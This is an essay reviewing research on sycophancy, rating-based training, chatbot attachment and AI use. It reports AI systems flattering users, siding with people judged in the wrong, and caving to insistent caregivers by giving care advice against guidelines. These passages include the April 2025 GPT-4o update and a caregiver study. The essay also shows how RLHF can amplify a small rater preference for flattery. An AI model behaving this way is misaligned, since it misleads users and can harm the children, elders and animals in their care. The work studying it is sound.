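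### How users rated them

To see whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the sample average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it doesn't arise just because people give higher ratings when they talk about their romantic relationships.

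When harm seemed to have already happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm. Users still rated conversations above average when they had adopted false beliefs, but gave much lower ratings when they had acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of such harm often included regret. People seem to have rated conversations based on what they knew at the time, and people who hold a false belief don't realize it is false.

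This evidence has clear weaknesses. Most people never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply.

Sharma and colleagues also mention that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People regularly defer to doctors and accountants, often sensibly. Someone who hates writing difficult emails may let Claude write one and give it a thumbs up, fully aware of what they have handed over. If people have the right to run their own lives, they surely also have the right to delegate parts of them. Researchers can't tell from a thumbs up whether someone has made that choice or has stopped thinking for themselves.

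### "Just decide for me"

The researchers then tested whether a reward model, like the users, gives disempowering answers high ratings. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply from an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then selected the answer that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these answers. If the model favoured disempowering answers, they should have been selected more often as the sets grew.

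Such answers became neither much more common nor much rarer. This is less worrying than the thumbs data, but it means the reward model did little to prevent them.

In one test conversation, a user with a report due at five is tired, distracted and hasn't eaten. They ask whether to "push thru or take a break??" and add "just decide for me". Both answers that the researchers compare recommend stopping to eat and then going back to the report. The first gives orders, including one to set a timer for 45 minutes. The second gives the same advice but adds that the user knows their own body and work better, and asks what sounds doable. The reward model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means about 73% of raters would choose the first answer.

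The grading model classed the orders as disempowering, but it is hard to see what this user lost. They asked for a decision about the next hour, got a reasonable one and could have ignored it. The other answer handed the decision back to someone who had just said they couldn't think straight. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version included a phrase like "but you know best". This example fits the idea that ratings reward harm no better than it fits the idea that people want to defer. It would be more troubling if the same person asked every hour for months. In some of the most dependent conversations, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

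### Advice about a quarrel

Sharma and colleagues only observed conversations, so they couldn't establish that flattery caused the higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that could establish this, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied "social sycophancy", in which a chatbot approves of the user and not just of the user's claims. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them even though it contradicts what they said.

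They began by measuring how common this was in 11 language models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or faulted it. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that approved or one that disapproved.

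| After approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined quarrels | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far people felt in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% and 15% higher | 9% higher |

People who got approval also trusted the chatbot more and, when the quarrel was their own, were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who got disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its approval influenced them just as much.

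Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group talked to a chatbot that weighed both sides because, the researchers explain, people often took neutral replies for approval. Without such a group, it's unclear how much flattery made people stubborn and how much condemnation made them contrite. It's also unsurprising that people gave lower ratings to a chatbot that condemned them.

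In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants had probably behaved well, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the misleading one. Making amends usually does people good, but apologizing to a bully may not. Straight after the conversation, the researchers recorded what people intended to do, but they didn't track whether people made up with anyone or later regretted it. The "dependence" in the title is likewise based on people's trust in the chatbot and what they said about using it again. Longer trials would be needed to find out whether the liking lasts.

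The experiments show that people rate approving answers above disapproving ones, and that the approval affects their judgement. Training can turn a 9% difference in quality ratings into a far larger difference in an assistant's behaviour.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Developers don't usually train an assistant to get the highest possible reward at any cost, because it might drift into strange answers that happen to score well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard goal, which is to maximise

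expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a small β lets the assistant move further from where it started.

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, a flattering one with reward r_F and a candid one with reward r_C. The starting model flatters with probability q, and the trained model with probability p. Training then looks for the p that maximises

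p × r_F + (1 − p) × r_C − β × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

At the maximum the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to p and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_F − r_C)/β)

Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. With any number of answers, each one's trained probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward.

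If 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer to the candid one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(gap/β), which is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model flatters about 98% of the time. The table gives the result for other majorities and penalties, assuming equal starting odds.

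| Raters who prefer flattery | Trained model flatters, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

When β is 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split, but with no penalty it would always give the majority's favourite answer, even if the majority were only 51%. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse", because minority preferences almost disappear. Even someone who thinks only preferences matter should object to this, because in the 98% case two in five raters wanted candour and the assistant offers it in about one of every 60 answers.

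The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it did so 10% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 86%, and if 1%, to about 37%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and point out that training will barely change a model that is confident in its answer whatever the user believes.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they assume that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, that ratings are the only source of reward, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible p. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and raters may prefer a candid one because it is also more useful. Developers also add other rewards and can stop training early. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can't entirely remove the bias, because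 the target itself is wrong.

The direction of the change also depends on the reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove that light training makes an assistant more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, a few agreeable answers with very high scores can have the same effect, even if corrections score higher on average. Score gaps favouring agreement were common in their experiments. On Sharma and colleagues' test conversations, however, picking the highest-scoring answers made little difference, so that reward model can't have scored disempowering answers much higher overall.

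### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that gave ratings more influence over the model's behaviour. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

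Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This is close to what one would expect from the derivation. But OpenAI called its assessment early, and it had made several changes at once, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the thumbs reward alone.

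Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

User feedback also helped reveal the mistake. OpenAI spent the weekend after the release watching how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it had recognised the problem. People may find flattery easier to recognise after several days of it, or when others report that ChatGPT called their ideas brilliant too. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

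### Asking for truth and choosing errors

When researchers ask people in general terms what they want from AI, few request flattery. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reanalysed an existing survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Many people wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure, and 18% did not want it to be biased or try to influence them.

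People who took the survey had also talked to language models and chosen between their answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked 50 of these conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two conversations, the user picked the answer with the most errors.

Two cases are too few to tell how often this happens, but it is easy to see how it could. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. One user, an expert on Italian comics, tested the model until it made something up. Most people don't know most subjects well enough to do that, and they can't mark down an error they don't notice. The two users may have wanted the truth and thought they were choosing it. If so, what they said they wanted didn't conflict with what they were trying to choose. A reward model trained on their choices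 would still learn to score the less accurate answer higher.

Raters can also dislike an answer because it is true. One person who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines considered the correct replies propaganda. Even among the 49% who asked for truthfulness, some wanted expert consensus, while others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular.

### Pressing for worse treatment

In all these cases, the user who liked the answer also lived with its consequences. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the consequences fall on someone else. They prepared 450 cases about children, older adults and animals from clinical guidelines and reference works. A language model played the parent, adult child or pet owner, so no real caregivers took part. In some conversations the caregiver only asked what to do, and in others the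 caregiver pressed for an option that was worse according to the guidelines.

The researchers examined cases where an AI adviser had answered the neutral question appropriately. A caregiver pressing for the worse option raised the share of these cases that ended in inappropriate care within five exchanges by 10 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with neutral conversations of the same length. Under this pressure, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases by its first reply, 42% by its second and 70% by its fifth. In one conversation, it offered a parent unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who spat up milk, while still listing its objections.

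A language model also did the grading, which calls for some caution. But two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and likewise found that pressure led to more bad advice.

None of the three reasons for following preferences gives the advisers much support here. A parent's wish may be evidence of what is good for a baby, but the guidelines are better evidence. The baby's wellbeing doesn't consist in the parent getting what they want. Parents have real authority over their children's care and may have good reasons to worry about cost, but the right to run their own lives doesn't entitle them to make bad choices for someone else.

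For 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers also tested whether the advisers gave way more to a patient who wanted the worse option or to a son or daughter who wanted it for the patient. They found no clear difference overall. An adviser that gives way to an old woman who would rather skip an exercise programme might be respecting her decision, but her son's reluctance to take her doesn't deserve the same respect, especially if nobody has asked her what she wants.

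### Where ratings work

Ratings are a much better guide for tasks such as coding, where people can judge an answer on the spot. Such tasks are common, and software alone accounted for about 40% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' main sample. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful after the GPT-4o update, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

Developers also report that newer models are less sycophantic. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Claude Opus 4.8's high scores for supporting users' autonomy also suggest a decline in sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, so their figure of 51% may well be too high for current assistants.

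The caregiver study makes this less reassuring, because it included 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. How sycophantic a model looks depends partly on how long the test lasts. Checking only Claude Sonnet 5's first replies to insistent caregivers would have found a problem in 7% of cases and missed most of the other problems.

Developers could give a thumbs down more weight than a thumbs up, since people who notice a fault can report it, while people who miss it may well approve of the answer. This would probably help with broken code and ignored instructions. But it wouldn't help the two people who picked the answers with the most errors, and it would increase the penalty for telling someone the truth about vaccines or about their part in a quarrel.

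## Chatbots and social media that people want to keep using

A thumbs up records what someone thinks straight after an answer, but developers can also look at whether people come back. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention but does check whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Checking this is sensible, since someone who comes back a week later has had time to find out whether the last advice worked. But people also go back to things that they no longer enjoy much and that do little for them.

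### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. Normally people want what they like. In a gambling addiction the two can separate, and someone can keep playing slot machines long after they stop enjoying it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a milder version of this happens with chatbots that try to befriend their users.

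The researchers asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. To make these versions, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's answers in a particular direction when added to its internal activity. Adding the full vector (a dose of +1) made the chatbot joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it (−1) made the chatbot cold and formal. The other doses were +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Users can often talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be formal, but not out of a steering vector, so people kept getting the dose they were assigned. The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotional and personal lives and the other half to debate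 UK policy.

After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions (both positive doses) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the whole trial, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or nearly 4 points. Boredom with the warm chatbots therefore explains only about half of the change, and the rest came from people growing to like the cold ones. People did not find the warm chatbots any more helpful, at the start or later.

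The main measure of wanting was what the researchers call separation distress. Every Friday, people rated how far they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Separation distress was 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. People who had used warm chatbots were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

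The evidence that people came to want the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that its early appeal faded. It rests on a single question, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People can also be sad to lose something simply because it was worth having. At the end, the researchers let people choose whether to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but users of warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to do so than users of cold ones. The researchers also paid people to turn up every weekday, so participants couldn't show how much they wanted the chatbot by using it more.

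Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting went up or down over the month.

| | Wanted it more | Wanted it less or no more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45% | 14% |
| Liked it less | 23% | 18% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less are the group to worry about. Warm chatbots put one extra person in that group for every 23 users (about 4%), so most of the group would presumably have been in it with a cold chatbot too. When people discussed their personal lives with a warm chatbot, one extra person in every 11 ended up in the group, compared with people who debated policy with a cold one.

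Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. Warm chatbots had no discernible effect on any of these measures compared with cold ones. For emotional health, the estimated difference was zero, and the margin of error was small enough to make a large benefit or harm within the month unlikely. People did feel slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot, but that effect shrank over time. Those who discussed their personal lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. This may be because the debates helped, but the evidence for that is a comparison with a separate group that used a chatbot only once, and the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

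### What first impressions would teach an assistant

Raters who compare answers from a single conversation judge a warm chatbot when its lead in appeal is greatest. Suppose 60% of people initially prefer the warm version, the same majority that flattery had in the earlier example, where training with a weak penalty turned that into 98%. If the reward gap then shrinks by 62%, as the lead in appeal did, only 54% prefer the warm version, but the same training still produces an assistant that is warm 82% of the time. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that collecting ratings later would reduce the bias towards warmth without removing it.

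Later ratings also would not have shown that the warm chatbots did nothing for people's health, because users still found them slightly more engaging at the end. Rewarding return visits instead might be worse, since some people wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less. Appeal and most measures of attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5, so a developer who adjusted an assistant's warmth to get the best ratings would end up near the level that made people most attached. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, and that models had been getting warmer each year.

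A hedonist could reasonably argue that if two chatbots are equally helpful and equally good for people's health, the slightly more pleasant one is better. But steering the model towards warmth also made it much more sycophantic on standard tests, and a month-long trial is too short to show what growing attachment does to someone over several years. These are reasons to hesitate, but neither shows that the people who preferred the warm chatbot were wrong about how pleasant it was.

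### Two weeks without AI assistants

Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with one another, so their trial provided little evidence about whether people would be better off with none. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants were using ChatGPT on other devices. For 84% of participants, the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT was to get things done, not to find company.

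Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. That is about enough to move someone from the middle of the group to being less lonely than 54% of it. They also saw more people in person and felt they had more support. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or took ideas to colleagues instead of asking an assistant. Their emotional state, broader wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations.

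The study admitted only people who would accept $40 a week to give up AI. Someone who needs an assistant to keep up at work, or who relies on one because of a disability, might well have refused, so the result may not apply to the people who value access most. The $40 is also only an upper limit on what a week of access was worth to participants, who might have accepted $5.

The groups differed in other ways besides access to AI. People in the two-week group who complied earned an $80 bonus, while those in the one-day group earned under $6. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. For example, if the people who left the one-day group were unusually sociable, their absence would make that group look lonelier than it was. Adjusting for dropout statistically gave similar results, but with an effect this small, even a little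 remaining bias could matter. Everyone also knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may be looking for improvements.

### When people demand money to give up something and feel better without it

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts, and randomly selected some to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Users wanted substantial sums, which by the usual economic standard means Facebook was making them better off, but those who left reported higher wellbeing than those who stayed. They also spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone.

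Afterwards, the people who had been away used Facebook less and would have accepted less money to give it up again. This fall in valuations is compatible with two explanations. They may have learned that they had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, in which case their first answers were a poor guide to their own good and the later ones are closer to an informed preference. Or a month away may have weakened a habit, in which case the preference itself had changed and it is harder to say whether the earlier or later preference should count.

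The people who felt better also knew less about the news, though they were less politically polarised. Someone who thinks citizens ought to follow an election closely might reasonably want to stay on Facebook that month and be slightly less happy, much as some students in Benjamin and colleagues' survey would take a job that made them less happy.

### Paying for something you wish nobody had

Users might also demand money to leave a platform because everyone they know is on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) separated how much people value using a platform from how much they value its existence. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks if everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much students would demand, or pay, to have the accounts of all participating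 students at their university deactivated, including their own.

The choices could have real consequences. When students named their price for leaving alone, for example, a computer picked a sum of money, and a student chosen for the study would get that sum only if they had said they would accept less. Students who inflated their price could therefore lose an offer they would have been glad to take.

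Bursztyn and colleagues found that users wanted an average of $55 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram while others stayed. But they would have paid an average of $24 to have everyone, including themselves, quit TikTok, and $6 for Instagram. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off if nobody had the app.

This sounds inconsistent, but it isn't. Call the value of a world without TikTok zero, and write u(1, X) for how well off a student is who uses TikTok when a share X of other students do, and u(0, X) for how well off they are if they don't use it while the others do. The two answers then give

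u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

u(1, X) = −$24

Subtracting the first from the second gives u(0, X) = −$79. The same steps for Instagram give −$53.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except the student | −$79 | −$53 |

A student who decides alone can only choose between the last two rows, and using the app is the better of the two. The best outcome is in the first row, which no student can bring about alone. So a perfectly rational person with plenty of self-control could pay up to $55 to keep TikTok and a further $24 to get rid of it for everybody. The researchers call this a product market trap. A follow-up brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason users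 gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. It was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

The same questions about map apps gave no sign of a trap, and only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without them. This makes it less likely that the students just disliked phones or technology companies. The pattern may extend beyond apps. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 44% of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex would rather live in a world without any of those brands.

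The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the Instagram users who refused were less likely to want it gone (39%, compared with 57% of those who agreed). The researchers also asked everyone directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform. For Instagram, this question gave a higher figure than choices about money did, but only 33% of TikTok users said yes, far fewer than the 60% whose choices about money implied it. Some people may like the idea of the whole campus being off TikTok for a month without wanting it to disappear for good.

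None of the three reasons for following preferences settles what to do about a trap. These students may judge their own interests correctly, and each gets the best available option. If they have a right to run their own lives, it lets them leave TikTok but not switch it off for the 40% of users who are glad it exists. A developer who studied only how people used the app would never learn that the majority wanted something else, because usage records don't show what people would choose for everyone.

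Bursztyn and colleagues did not study chatbots, and a private conversation with one is in some ways more like using a map. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how other people's use of AI might still matter. If you stop asking colleagues for ideas because an assistant is quicker, they lose a conversation too, even if they don't use AI. Zhao and colleagues' trial couldn't measure what happens when a whole office changes, because it changed the habits of a few hundred people scattered across the United States while nearly everyone around them carried on as usual.

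### What people engage with and what they say they want to see

Social media companies mostly choose what to show people by predicting what they will click on, reply to or linger over. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of ranking on Twitter with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

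Users rated the engagement ranking's tweets slightly higher overall than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked were much angrier, and its selections left readers with a lower opinion of the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so for politics at least, time spent was a misleading guide to what people said they wanted.

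Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by users' own answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, and it made readers happier, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences therefore made the feed more pleasant, but may also have made it confirm more of what people already believed. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions to choose from might find civil disagreement that people would welcome. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the new order reduced hostility without cutting out the other side in this way.

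### Whether these users are choosing badly

Despite these studies, people who keep using chatbots and social media may not be making a mistake. In an August 2025 post that *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, distinguished between good and bad reliance on ChatGPT. Altman thought heavy reliance was fine if people were making progress towards their own goals and their life satisfaction was rising over the years. It was bad if they felt better after talking but were "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)", or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt that they couldn't.

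Few of the people in these trials clearly fail this test. The warm chatbots had no measurable effect on health, so the 23% who liked them less and wanted them more may have lost only time, and they were paid for it. Forty-five per cent of participants liked and wanted the chatbot more as the month went on, which is normal when something is going well, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. The students on TikTok knew what they were doing. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, about 42% of the people who described how two weeks without AI had affected their social lives reported little or no change, and another 9% reported worse or mixed effects.

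The effects are also small enough for other benefits to outweigh them. A student who uses ChatGPT to get through a heavy term might care more about finishing their degree than about their mood in a given fortnight, and so accept being very slightly lonelier, even after reading the study. Zhao and colleagues measured how long people worked but not how much they got done, which is the main benefit many people want from an assistant.

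However, the studies were short. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the gap in daily social contact between the two groups was still widening when the two weeks ended, and people who had used ChatGPT for longer gained more from giving it up. The trial may therefore understate the effects of years of use. It may also overstate them, because people could tire of calling friends for recipes within a few months. The average difference was 0.10 standard deviations, but it may have been large for a few people.

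The best evidence that people were mistaken is that some of them used these products less after a break. Allcott and colleagues' participants kept using Facebook less after they were no longer paid to stay away. Zhao and colleagues' two-week group also reported using AI less a fortnight later, though among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference from the other group was not statistically significant. People who had never tried a break may not have known that they would prefer to use these products less. This is a reason for assistants to make breaks easy to try, which still lets people decide for themselves afterwards.

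### The protests at GPT-4o's removal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, from most users' accounts. There was "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Within days Altman restored the model for paying users and called its sudden removal a mistake.

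*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, such as a creative business built around the way it wrote, and about 27% described an attachment to it. Many also objected to having no say. One compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away" and telling the child it doesn't know what it wants.

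*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort the posts. Nearly 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and many gave two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The way it talked and the quality of its answers | 31% |
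| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Help with their own work and a shared history | 11% |

The protesters were a tiny and unrepresentative group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's full collection from 6,270, when ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users. Some people also saw the protests as a sign of a problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose retiring it, which would make the attachment a safety problem. OpenAI had also needed to correct GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

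Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some support to the sceptics. Sadness rose most in the week when people were about to lose their chatbot, including among those who had a cold one, so distress at losing a model is little evidence of how much good it was doing. The trial also found that people came to like cold chatbots more over time. In August 2025, the protesters were comparing a model they had used for months with one they had used for hours, and many of those who called GPT-5 cold might have come to like it.

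If that explanation were right, later protests should have been smaller, but they weren't. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after people could first try its successor, and Wu found that posting peaked around that date. Some of these people may have kept choosing GPT-4o and barely tried the alternative. Others must have used both models more than any rater who compares two answers for a minute, and their judgement of which one suited them is better evidence than most of the data used to train a reward model.

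The complaint about rights doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was good for anyone. A right to run your own life presumably doesn't oblige a company to offer a product forever, and OpenAI could retire a model because it cost too much to run. But retiring one because users had become too fond of it would be paternalism, and would need evidence that these particular users were worse off. A month-long trial of a different model with randomly assigned strangers can't provide that evidence. OpenAI did present less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the protesters had some reason to think the company was judging what was good for them.

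Whatever a company's reason for removing a model, users can ask for time to prepare. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, though Platformer had recommended several months. Two weeks may be enough to move work instructions to another model. But one person in Lai's study thought their companion Rui existed only in GPT-4o, and it is harder to say how long a user like that needs.

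## Preferences shaped by hardship or by the AI system itself

Using a chatbot can make people more attached to it, but hardship can change what they want, or what they complain about, far more. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed people in Singur, near Calcutta. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did. Amartya Sen, who made the survey famous in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), pointed out that no widow called her health "indifferent", the vaguer and more subjective of the two answers. Widows in Bengal generally had less food, medical care and standing than widowers, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier.

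The two groups may have differed in other ways. Jensen's *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India* reports that even in the 1990s, about 55% of Indian women aged 60 and over were widows, while about 15% of men that age were widowers. Men usually married younger women and could remarry more easily, so those who stayed widowers may have been unusually old or ill. That could explain some of the gap in reported health, but surely not all of it.

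More recent Indian surveys show a similar mismatch. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier people report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die younger. In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) found that where older women lived affected how they perceived their health, even after allowing for objective signs of illness and disability. Low expectations are only one possible cause. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's answers with diagnostic tests and found that people substantially underreported high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so someone who never sees a doctor may not know they have it. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's ratings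 of their overall health predict mortality fairly reliably, so it would be a mistake to discard them.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the lack of grapes caused this view, through a process the fox neither noticed nor controlled, so his contentment is a poor reason for leaving the grapes out of reach.

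Elster separates this from two other ways in which people come to want less. A Stoic who trains himself to want only what he can have has chosen to change, and Elster doesn't object to that. The other way is to learn from experience. Someone who has lived in both the country and the city, and prefers the city, will probably still prefer it after moving back to the country. If their preference switches every time they move, they are probably just adjusting to wherever they live. This suggests testing a preference by giving people the missing option and seeing whether they still don't want it, though the test takes time and someone has to provide the option.

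### What satisfaction leaves out

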